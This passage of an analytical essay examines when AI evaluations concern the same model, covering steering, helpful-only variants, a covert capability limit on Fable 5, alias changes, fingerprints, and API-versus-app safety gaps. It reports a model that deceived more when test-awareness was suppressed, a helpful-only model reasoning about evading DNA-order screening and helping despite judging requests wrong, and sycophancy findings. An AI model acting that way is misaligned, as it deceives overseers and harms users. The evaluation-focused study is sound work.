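Anthropic used steering on Mythos 5 to suppress internal signs that the model recognized it was being tested. It tried three vectors linked to this recognition and five control vectors. One of the three clearly raised the model's score for unprompted deception in automated audits, while the others had smaller and less consistent effects. In the transcripts that changed most, the model's reasoning often included a concern that its answer didn't take into account. Steering left the weights file unchanged, so a checker who knew only that the file was the same would have expected the same audit result.

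A better rule is to count every number used in the computation, wherever it is stored, and to record when each one applies. We might call these numbers the effective weights. Under this rule, a merged adapter and a separate one count as the same, apart from rounding, but a steered model differs from an unsteered one. If a classifier controls when steering is on, the service has two sets of effective weights under one name, and the checker needs to know which set each request gets.

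**Helpful-only versions** deliberately differ from the released model. Developers train them without refusals because refusals can hide what a model can do. Much of Anthropic's evidence on biological weapons comes from a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5. Anthropic says it did not directly compare this version with the final model but expects their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

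That expectation is reasonable, because teaching a model to refuse need not remove what it knows. But there is some evidence that the helpful-only version still hesitates. Anthropic had another model screen 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version, for signs of refusal or holding back. Staff then read the nine most suspicious. In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing but went ahead, and in two it reasoned that it should not try too hard to evade screening of DNA orders. Anthropic saw no sign that the hesitation made the work materially worse. If it did, the tests would have understated the danger, which is a more serious error in a risk assessment than overstating it.

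Anthropic also audited the helpful-only version for misaligned behavior. It still very rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative, but its actions matched its stated views less well. It would recognize that helping with a request was wrong and then help anyway. Anthropic left cooperation with misuse out of the comparison because a version trained not to refuse will do worse there. So the two versions may count as the same model for a claim about knowledge of biology, roughly the same for some claims about alignment, and completely different for a claim about refusals.

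Anthropic applies findings from one set of weights to another when it judges capability, and findings from one configuration to another when it judges alignment. Neither practice is improper, but each depends on an argument about what the difference in weights or configuration can affect.

### The invisible limits on Fable 5

For two days in June 2026, anyone testing Fable 5 faced this problem in practice. The model launched with a safeguard against people using it to build competing frontier models (the most advanced AI systems). The safeguard targeted work such as pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic said it was concerned that the model might speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but lack comparable safeguards.

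The card has since changed, but Willison (2026) and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes for One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* preserve the original wording. For cybersecurity and biology, users would see that another model had taken over. For frontier model development, Fable 5 would keep answering and users would get no notice, but the safeguards would make it less effective "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning includes techniques such as LoRA adapters.

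Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The disclosure was one paragraph in a 319-page document, and researchers found it within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected their reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about researchers who apply AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

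Anthropic reversed the policy almost immediately. It told Fortune and Wired that it would make the safeguards visible, and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". In a fuller explanation for developers, which Willison reproduces, the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it to learn what triggers it. An invisible one can target a narrower set of requests and catch fewer harmless ones, which let Anthropic release the model sooner. Under the new policy, flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for the refusal.

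Mowshowitz accepted the logic but thought the harm far outweighed the benefit. He put the share of affected organizations at 0.1%, and pointed out that far more would start to wonder whether every odd answer about machine learning was deliberate. In his view, openly downgrading ten times as many requests would do less harm.

Anyone running tests had the same reason for suspicion. Suppose a benchmark has 200 programming tasks, 50 of them about training infrastructure, and the unmodified model solves 80% of each kind. If the hidden safeguard had halved its success on those 50, the score would have fallen from 80% to 70%, and the tester would have seen no refusal or change of model. Although the safeguard affected only 0.03% of all traffic, the requests it targets can make up most of a benchmark.

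Whether Fable 5 still had "the same weights" as Mythos 5 when the safeguard was active depends on which of the three methods Anthropic used. Anthropic never specified which it used on a given request. Prompt modification changes only the text that the model reads, so the weights are the same on any definition. Steering and adapters leave the original file intact but change the effective weights. The distinction hardly matters to someone checking a claim, because any of the three could lower the score without changing the original file, and outsiders could not tell when one was active.

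The revised card contains some further evidence that such changes affect more than the skill they target. Anthropic describes the first version of the safeguard as a runtime modification of Claude's capabilities. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and the model showed apparent distress. The version that launched caused no such increase in distress. The original card also had a footnote on the alignment properties of models running with the safeguard, which Anthropic removed on June 11 as no longer relevant. Anthropic had evidently thought that the alignment of a modified model needed separate comment, even though the underlying weights were the same.

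The episode also shows why anyone who quotes a system card has to record the edition as well as the title and date. The June 11 edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still has June 9 on its cover. So does a later edition, which contains a June 25 correction to the stated level of alignment risk, from "low" to "very low".

### Whether the same result follows

For capability, the weights view works well when the safeguards don't intervene. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that each model attempted five times, Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Fable 5 scored 95%. By the formula given earlier, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, so chance could easily account for the gap. On a harder version of the benchmark the scores were 80.3% and 80%, and on a test of operating a computer both scored 85%. Fable fell behind where the safeguards did intervene,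 as in about a fifth of the trials on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1.

The agreement does not hold in cybersecurity. Given known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports no score for Fable 5, but concludes that it performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks because its classifiers consistently fire. On ExploitBench, another test of attacks on browser software, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Both 88.4% and something near 8.8% are fair answers about one set of weights, the first for a government asking what a thief could do with them and the second for a company asking what a customer can do with the product.

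The inference about alignment is harder to assess. Anthropic itself describes Fable's overall behavior as a mixture of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. In the simplest model of such a mixture, if a share $q$ of conversations goes to Opus, the rate of some bad behavior is

$$m_{\text{Fable}}=(1-q)\,m_{\text{Mythos}}+q\,m_{\text{Opus}}$$

Suppose Mythos misbehaves in 2% of conversations and Opus in 4%. At launch, fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. With a fallback rate of $q=0.05$, Fable would misbehave in 2.1% of conversations, which is certainly "similar" to Mythos's 2%. In Anthropic's audit of attempted misuse, however, fallback occurred in more than half of the transcripts, and with $q=0.5$ Fable's rate would be 3%. The real calculation is more complicated, because the requests that trigger fallback are unusual and the second model takes over a conversation that the first has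 already shaped.

By September Anthropic had also tested the whole system directly. For version 5.1 it ran about 720 audit investigations per configuration with the safeguards on, and each investigation generally contained many conversations. Anthropic found that fallback made Fable 5.1 slightly worse on several measures of alignment, because the model that took over was less well aligned. That model was also less capable of giving dangerous help. The June inference therefore looks about right for ordinary use, but it missed this small effect on alignment. The audit also leaves Mowshowitz's question open, because it was not designed to separate the effect of fallback from that of the name or of the model's awareness of classifiers.

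Knowing that two models share weights helps a checker least when the claim is about misuse. Fable and Mythos are separate products because they respond differently to dangerous requests. If one team in the opening example had tested Mythos and the other Fable, they could have measured refusal rates of 12% and 19% without either making a mistake. Anthropic has also revised Fable's classifiers since launch, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains, so a result for Fable can become outdated even if the weights haven't changed.

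A test of the bare weights can still help assess the risk of misuse by showing how much is at stake if the safeguards fail. If Mythos 5 completes an attack, an intruder who gets past Fable's classifiers may be able to obtain the same help. If Mythos fails, that doesn't show the help is unavailable. The testers may not have found the right prompt, or the model may have refused or held back, which is why developers train helpful-only versions.

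## The same name and the same date

People outside a provider can rarely inspect a closed model's weights, so papers and audits identify the model by name, and careful ones add a date. The date may be part of the name, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06, or it may be the day of the test. By this rule, two tests concern the same model if they used the same dated name, or the same undated name at the same time. The rule's main advantage is that anyone can apply it. How well it works depends on how the provider uses the name, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make different promises about that.

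### What the providers promise

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names that move to newer versions | Undated names such as gpt-4o | Short aliases for models before the 4.6 generation | Names ending in "latest" |
| Names meant to stay put | Dated names | Every full model ID, dated or not | "Stable" names such as gemini-3.5-flash |
| Minimum notice before retirement | 6 months for most models, 3 for specialized ones, possibly 2 weeks for previews | 60 days for public models | 2 weeks for previews |
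| What a retired name does | Stops accepting requests | Returns an error | Often leads to a newer model |

In older documentation, OpenAI explained that an undated name points to the latest version and that each response includes the exact version that produced it. A tester who called gpt-4o and saved the full response can therefore later identify the snapshot that produced it. OpenAI also warned developers that the same prompt could work differently after a move from gpt-4o-2024-05-13 to gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Two snapshots from one family are different models for most testing purposes, even though people call both GPT-4o.

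In 2025, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company usually moved an alias within a week of releasing a new snapshot, and it recommended full version names for finished products. Anthropic dropped the date from new names with the 4.6 generation, and it now calls it a misconception that the undated names follow the latest release. It promises not to update the "weights or configuration" behind an existing ID, but it uses "configuration" narrowly, since it can still change the software around the weights. Anthropic considers such a change the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently.

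Google makes the loosest promise, saying only that stable models "usually don't change". It moves its "latest" names with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. Google pointed gemini-flash-latest to gemini-3-flash-preview on January 21, 2026 and to gemini-3.5-flash on May 19. Because Google publishes these switches, a reader can work out that a test of gemini-flash-latest on March 1 used gemini-3-flash-preview, but only if the testers reported the day of the test and not just the date their paper was published.

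### After the retirement date

Providers withdraw even the names they promise not to change. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that Claude Opus 4.1, dated August 5, 2025, retired exactly a year later. Claude Opus 4 lasted 13 months and Claude Haiku 3 about 25. For current models, Anthropic gives tentative retirement dates at least a year after release, so Fable 5 should remain available until at least June 9, 2027.

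OpenAI will shut down o3 and the first GPT-5 snapshot on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4.1 and the August and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, with exceptions for safety and compliance. But it lists October 14, 2026 as the notice date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, only three months before their shutdown.

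A year is short by the standards of academic publishing. Suppose a team measures Opus 4.1's refusal rate in February 2026 and a journal publishes the result in September. Nobody who learns of the claim from the journal can rerun the test on Anthropic's API, because the model has already been retired. The claim may still be true. If the team saved the answers, other researchers can check how it scored them, for example whether it counted half an answer as a refusal, but they can't reword the requests or repeat them to see how much the count varies. A mistake in how the team sent the requests may be impossible to find.

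Testers can sometimes still use a model after its developer shuts it down. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep running an old model. Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud service set their own retirement schedules for Claude, so a model that has left Anthropic's API may still run there, although a tester has to check whether the host's configuration matches. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models public again at some point. Until then, anyone checking a claim about a retired Claude model needs either another host or help from Anthropic, the company the claim is about.

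A tester who gets an error message at least knows that the model is gone. Google often sends the request to a different model instead. Since October 8, 2026, it has routed requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash, and requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. By then, Gemini 3.7 Flash had been out for eight weeks and Gemini 3.5 Flash for less than five months. In July, Gemini 3.5 Flash was still Google's example of a stable name.

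If the two teams in the opening example had sent their 500 requests to gemini-3.5-flash in September and November, the first would have tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and the second Gemini 3.6 Flash. Neither would have seen an error. Both would have recorded the same model name, and the second team would have had no reason to doubt that their refusal rates were comparable unless it had read the release notes.

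The replacement can come from a different product line. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements, records that since December 1 requests for gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced this change 29 days beforehand, after saying in September that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. On December 15, Gemini 4 Carbon will replace Gemini 4 Argon, which was released on October 13, and Google warns that Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks. Some old scripts will fail on the new models because Google has removed settings that they use. Such a failure would alert anyone trying to replicate a result that the model had changed, but a script that sends only a question may run as before.

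Google Cloud, by contrast, offers advice on fixing the errors that appear when a model reaches its retirement date. So a retired Gemini name may produce an error through one Google service and an answer from a newer model through another.

The settings used in the original test may become unavailable even while the model snapshot is still available. Researchers have long set the temperature to 0 to make answers more repeatable. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, where requests that include it now fail. Older versions of Anthropic's API still accept it for Claude models before 4.7, so someone repeating a temperature-0 test of Opus 4.6 has to use one of those versions. Original reports seldom include the API version.

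### What OpenAI's fingerprints show

For some of its models, OpenAI has offered an identifier more specific than a dated name. Responses from its older Chat Completions API can include a system_fingerprint, a short string of characters. Microsoft, which sells access to the same models, says the string represents the backend configuration the model runs with and advises developers to monitor it for backend changes. If a dated name always referred to one unchanging configuration, one might expect all responses under that name to have the same fingerprint.

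Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints between March 11 and May 10, 2026, divided equally among six model names. In each measurement they sent the same prompt 100 times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. They used one American account and a stable internet address throughout, so nothing on their side should have altered the string.

| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
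|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

These figures put a limit on how often two testers would see the same string. If $p_k$ is the share of requests that return fingerprint $k$, the chance that two requests picked at random from the sample have matching fingerprints is

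$$\sum_k p_k^2 \le \max_k p_k.$$

For gpt-4o the right-hand side is 10.4%, so two random requests would have different fingerprints at least 89.6% of the time. Even for the May 2024 snapshot, the steadiest of the six names, they would differ at least 81% of the time. A developer following the advice to treat each new fingerprint as a warning would get warnings almost constantly.

The fingerprints are more useful for seeing where an alias leads. The names gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 fingerprints, or 88.3% of those seen under the alias and 94.0% of those seen under the snapshot. This is consistent with OpenAI's documentation that the alias led to the August snapshot at the time. The May and November snapshots shared no fingerprints with any other name, which suggests that a fingerprint depends partly on the model. If it depended only on the machines and their software, models running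 on the same machines would probably have shared some.

The match is looser for GPT-4.1, where 67 fingerprints appeared only under the alias and 7 only under the dated name. Requests to the alias may have reached machines that requests to the dated name did not, or the measurements may have run at different times and picked up different fingerprints. The counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

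Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names, including the dated snapshots, is stable enough to serve as a reference. Their data support a narrower conclusion, that the fingerprint cannot confirm that two requests reached the same configuration. The data do not show that the model behaved differently from one fingerprint to the next, since a new string may reflect a different chip or a software update that leaves every average unchanged. They also do not show that OpenAI broke its promise about dated names, because that promise covers the model version and not the machines it runs on.

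Some evidence suggests that the weights did stay fixed, at least in an earlier period. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, researchers sent hourly requests to 189 hosted models in 2025 and tracked the scores each gave to possible next tokens. They found 37 suspected changes, but none among OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06. During the same months, they detected a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. Their method detected only large, sudden shifts, so it could have missed smaller changes, and they had stopped collecting this data before the fingerprint study began. Still, taken together, the two studies most likely mean that OpenAI runs its dated snapshots on a large and changing set of machines, and that most of the new fingerprints have little effect on test results.

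Even a constant fingerprint would have been limited evidence that nothing had changed. OpenAI decides what goes into the string and does not publish how it computes it, so an outsider could not know which changes would leave it the same. OpenAI has now deprecated the field and left it out of its newer Responses API.

### New weights under an old name

A model can change while its undated name stays the same, as GPT-4o did in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI began sending an updated version to users on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. According to OpenAI's account from early May, the company edited the system prompt on the night of April 27 to reduce the problem, and on April 28 it began returning to the previous version, which took about a day.

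Someone who asked ChatGPT the same question three times could have reached the old weights on April 23, the new weights on April 26, and the new weights with an edited system prompt on the morning of April 28. On April 24, while the update was rolling out, two people asking at the same moment could have reached different weights.

OpenAI traced the flattery to training that gave too much weight to short-term user approval, such as thumbs-up ratings. Before the release, its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. An outside checker rerunning an ordinary benchmark that weekend might also have concluded that nothing important had changed.

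Earlier evaluations of GPT-4o's persona and reasoning remained true of the version tested, and they became relevant to ChatGPT again after OpenAI reversed the update. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore go too far when they write that the update made those evaluations invalid. Researchers who had used a dated snapshot through the API had OpenAI's promise that it would stay the same. The update was a problem for studies that had used ChatGPT itself or chatgpt-4o-latest, a name that OpenAI described as continuously following the version in ChatGPT. A tester using that name during those days could not tell from the name alone which GPT-4o had answered.

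OpenAI still updates some models without renaming them. On May 28, 2026, for example, it announced a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API. Some researchers have asked for fixed versions. In a *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum, one user asked for a dated snapshot of the fast GPT-5 chat model so that published results would stay reproducible. The user did not mind if OpenAI kept the model's built-in instructions secret, as long as they stayed the same. This is a sensible compromise for replication, because a second team can repeat a test on a configuration it cannot see as long as the configuration does not change, but an auditor would also need proof that it had not changed.

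Identifying the version matters more when regulators are investigating. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could generate sexualized images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of American state attorneys general demanded that xAI fix the problem. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later released as the fix. A regulator who tests Grok today and gets no such images knows only that the current service passes the test. Without knowing both versions, the regulator cannot tell what xAI changed or whether the faulty version is still running somewhere else.

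People have worried since at least the summer of 2023 that models change while their names stay the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had apparently fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI was secretly making GPT-4 worse.

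The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon showed that the figures had a different explanation. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which display neatly in a chat window but cause an error in a Python interpreter. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had run the answers unedited, so they counted a correct program inside those marks as a failure. Their test of prime numbers used only primes. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". A program that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a list of primes and 50% on a list that is half primes, even though it cannot recognize primes.

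When Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that were not prime, the fall in accuracy was smaller, from 84% to 51%. GPT-4's behavior had changed, and anyone whose software directly ran the code it wrote would have noticed. But the experiment was weak evidence that the model had lost an ability. It was also no evidence of a secret change behind a fixed name, because the versions compared were explicitly different, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out. OpenAI offered them as separate dated snapshots.

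### Tested before release

A dated name identifies a model only from its release onward. Some of the most widely quoted results come from earlier versions that never had their own public name.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a model called o3, and the ARC Prize Foundation published the model's results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The model solved 75.7% of the semi-private test puzzles within the foundation's spending limit, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model called o3, which solved 41% of the same kind of puzzles at low effort and 53% at medium effort in the foundation's tests.

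With 100 puzzles in the test, the formula from the opening section gives a standard error of about 7 points for the difference between 75.7% and 53%. The gap is more than three times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The two measurements could both be correct, because OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December. The released version was tuned for use in products and ran with less computing power. OpenAI had also trained the December version, but not the released one, on public ARC-AGI training puzzles. With so many differences, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed to the drop.

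The foundation now calls the December version o3-preview to distinguish it from the released o3, but the public still can't check the result because it never had access to o3-preview. After December 11, 2026, the released o3 will also no longer be available through OpenAI's standard API.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it let anyone download the weights. It also advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That rating put the model in second place, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version", as Meta's announcement mentioned, and the downloadable weights were different. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customized to appeal to human voters. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the site.

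Anyone could hash the public Maverick file to confirm they had the right one, but this didn't help them check the advertised rating, because Meta had not released the weights that were rated. An exact identifier for the released model is useful for checking a claim only if the claim includes the same identifier. Meta could have avoided most of the confusion by reporting the rating of the version it released, or the ratings of both versions.

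Companies have commercial reasons to show off an early or specially tuned version of a model. Safety testers can also end up with a version that differs from the released one, because their work takes weeks and the developer often keeps training the model in the meantime. For OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, outside experts and the company's own tests for catastrophic risks used a near-final checkpoint, while some of the other safety tests used the released one. OpenAI said the later training had improved how the model followed instructions and formats, and judged that the earlier results still applied. As noted above, the UK AI Security Institute also tested Mythos 5 on checkpoints from before its release.

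OpenAI's judgment about o1 is a claim of sameness in the sense defined earlier, that the remaining differences change the result too little to matter. OpenAI based this judgment on what the later training was for. That is relevant evidence, but the GPT-4o update shows that training with a modest aim can have effects its developers did not intend. Running some of the same tests on both checkpoints would provide stronger evidence.

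How well an early result applies to the released model also depends on whether the checkpoint succeeded or failed. If an early checkpoint can write a working attack on a web browser, the released weights probably can too, unless later training removed the skill. If the checkpoint fails, the released model may still succeed after a few more weeks of training, since better instruction-following alone can help a model finish a long task. Refusal rates transfer worst because developers often adjust refusals late, sometimes in response to what the safety testers found. In that case the early test was useful because it led to changes in the model, but its figures no longer describe the model people use.

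An auditor with temporary access to a checkpoint can prepare for the quick automated comparison suggested earlier by running the requests before the access ends and saving the complete answers and all the settings. The auditor can then send the same requests to the public model on the day of its release.

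## The same model in the API and in the app

A new model is usually available through both the API and a consumer app on the day it is released. The name and date match, and as far as outsiders can tell, so do the weights. By every rule discussed so far, a test in the app and a test through the API concern the same model. Yet the two often give different results, because the app adds its own system prompt, tools and settings, while the API leaves these to the user. A stricter rule would also require the same surface, which in practice means the same prompt, tools and harness.

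### What the app adds

When someone types a question into an app, the model receives it along with a good deal of other text.

Most of that text is usually the system prompt. In its system prompt for claude.ai, Anthropic tells the model to treat political views even-handedly, to avoid precise diet figures when a conversation shows signs of an eating disorder, and not to suggest substitutes for self-harm that involve physical discomfort. Anthropic also specifies which eating disorder helpline to recommend, because an older one has closed.

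An app may also add notes from the user's earlier conversations (its "memory"), web search results, and material from connectors, which link the app to accounts such as email or file storage. The model can therefore receive different text from two people who type the same words.

The provider chooses the app's default settings, and users can't always change them. When Anthropic lowered the default effort in March 2026, Claude Code users could raise it again, but Fortune (2026) reported that Pro subscribers using Cowork or the desktop version of Claude could not.

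Age rules also differ. Anthropic requires claude.ai users to be adults, but it lets other companies use its API in products for minors if they add further safeguards. A test on claude.ai therefore shows what adults get from Anthropic, but not necessarily what a child gets from another company's product, which might run the same weights with a prompt that Anthropic did not write.

### Anthropic's paired figures

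The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how the app's additions affect safety results. Anthropic ran many of its safety tests twice on the final weights, once through the API without a system prompt and once on claude.ai with a near-final version of the app's prompt. The main set of harmful requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic switched off its production classifiers for both runs. Results were better on claude.ai, and Anthropic credits the app's system prompt with the improvement.

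The table shows how often the models' answers to harmful requests did not help with the harm. The last column compares the shares that did help.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai | Harmful answers, API relative to claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 11 times as many |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 7 times as many |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 4 times as many |
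| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 2.5 times as many |

On the API, Fable 5.1 gave some harmful help in 5.33% of its answers to harmful requests, compared with 0.47% on claude.ai. The failure rate was about eleven times as high through the API.

Which model looks safer also depends on whether the models are tested through the API or in the app. Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model, is 1.7 points behind Opus 5 on the API and 1.0 point ahead of it on claude.ai, and both differences are larger than the margins of error. It looks like the least safe of the four models on the API, but nearly ties for first place on claude.ai. The effect of the app ranges from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 11, so no standard correction can convert an API figure into an app figure.

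Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's shortfall on the API to questions about illegal drugs. In one test, the model declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's graders counted many such answers as failures, even when the answers discouraged drug use. A harm-reduction charity might grade them differently, so some of the 5.33% reflects Anthropic's policy on what counts as harm.

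The app's added caution also leads to a few unnecessary refusals. Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of sensitive but harmless requests on claude.ai and none through the API. Compared with the API, the app prevents 486 harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests and adds 34 unnecessary refusals per 10,000 sensitive but harmless ones. If users send more than about 14 sensitive but harmless requests for each harmful one, the unnecessary refusals outnumber the harmful answers prevented. The added caution may still be worthwhile, because a harmful answer can do much more damage than a refusal.

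The gap is widest in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic had another Claude model play a user with a scripted persona and goals, then counted the conversations in which the tested model responded appropriately throughout. Fable 5.1 did so in 60% of conversations (±14) on the API and 94% (±7) on claude.ai. If the two margins are independent, the margin on the difference is

$$\sqrt{14^2+7^2}\approx 16,$$

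so the app improved the result by somewhere between 18 and 50 points. On long conversations about elections, by contrast, the model scored 90% (±5) on the API and 88% (±6) on claude.ai, so there the app made no measurable difference. The two surfaces can count as the same for a claim about election questions while being far apart for one about self-harm.

Even these figures don't describe exactly what customers get. API requests to Fable 5.1 normally pass through production classifiers, which Anthropic switched off for these tests. Anthropic also changed the app's prompt before launch, adding wording to keep the model from describing self-harm as an effective way to cope. It doesn't specify whether the 94% dates from before or after that edit. The pairs are good evidence of how much a prompt can affect the results, but an outsider who repeats the tests on either public service should expect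 somewhat different numbers.

Anthropic also uses the name "Fable 5.1" for more than one configuration. In the text of this part of the card, it means the model on claude.ai with the app's system prompt and no production classifiers, while "Mythos 5.1" means the model on the API without a system prompt. But the tables list both results under "Fable 5.1" or, for elections, under "Mythos 5.1". In the card's cyber section, "Fable 5.1" means the public product protected by classifiers. Quoting the 99.53% and a cyber result together as facts about Fable 5.1 would therefore combine results from two configurations.

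### What outside comparisons found

Independent researchers have compared apps with APIs on a wider range of tests, and the app does not always score higher. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They sent each question to the app and to the closest matching API model within seconds of each other, five times each. They used fresh browser sessions, switched off memory, and disabled tools where they could. They could not turn off Gemini's web search, so they asked the model not to use it.

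Across nine benchmarks, systems scored an average of 3.4 points higher through the API than in the app (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6). The API and app scores differed significantly in 42 of the 63 pairs of system and benchmark, and the app scored higher in two of those 42. The apps were also less consistent, with two runs of the same question both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

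The gap between the API and the app varied widely by benchmark, from 0.3 points on a set of school science questions to 11.9 points on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In that test, the model reads a person's account of a conflict and judges whether the person was in the wrong, then does the same for a version with the moral roles reversed. Siding with the writer both times counts as sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 27% of cases through the API and 56% in the app. The average gap on the other eight benchmarks was about 2.4 points.

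Even a gap of a few points between the API and the app can matter when people choose between models. Through the API, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 3.2 points higher overall than GPT-5.3 Instant, but its score was 4.6 points lower in ChatGPT than through the API. On a benchmark of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%).

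Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the apps' behavior through the API. Adding publicly circulated system prompts made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the apps' answers but did not close the gap in accuracy. Across five systems, the average absolute gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature had no significant effect, and changing how long the model reasoned had a significant effect in only one case.

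This result is likely compatible with Anthropic's, where the system prompt apparently made most of the difference, for two reasons. First, Anthropic used its own current prompt, while the circulated copies may have been incomplete or out of date. Second, Anthropic's tests also covered subjects that the prompt addresses directly, such as self-harm, and a prompt contains little about school science. A checker who copies an app's published prompt into the API may therefore get a fair picture of how the app handles self-harm but should not assume that everything else will match.

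The remaining gap could come from hidden routing, the serving software or the weights. Providers do not generally reveal which checkpoint produced each answer in an app, so Wang and colleagues could match the models only by name. If the app runs slightly different weights, part of the 3.4-point gap is a difference between two models with the same name. Whatever the cause, a buyer who relies on an API score to judge the app is misled.

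Other comparisons confirm that the direction of the difference varies. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user drifting into conspiracy theories or mania, in 56 conversations of 20 turns. Research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand for half the conversations, and software sent them to OpenAI's API for the rest. Graders scored how often and how strongly the chatbot flattered the user, encouraged delusions or gave harmful advice. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared four models and found more sycophancy in the app for three of them, with DeepSeek the exception on moral questions. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), researchers scored how far models endorsed a pseudoscientific claim. Lower figures are better in every row.

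| Measure | Model | API | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with the writer in both versions of a conflict | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.4% | 55.8% |
| Moral sycophancy | DeepSeek | 82.3% | 43.0% |
| Flattery, delusion and other bad behavior, score per turn | GPT-4o | 12.7 | 7.4 |
| The same | GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Endorsement of a pseudoscientific claim, score | GPT-4.1 | 34.7 | 12.6 |
| The same | Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |

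The figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5 come from only 14 conversations per model in ChatGPT and 14 through the API. That is enough to show that GPT-4o behaved worse through the API, but the small difference for GPT-5 is well within the margin of error. GPT-4o also referred users to outside help about 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API.

The same model can behave more or less safely in a consumer app than through the API, so testing only one doesn't show whether the other will do better or worse. The provider writes the app's safety instructions, so one might expect the app to be more careful, and sometimes it is, as on claude.ai. But *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which gave seven models psychological questionnaires, found lower hostility scores through the API than in the app.

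### Tools and harness

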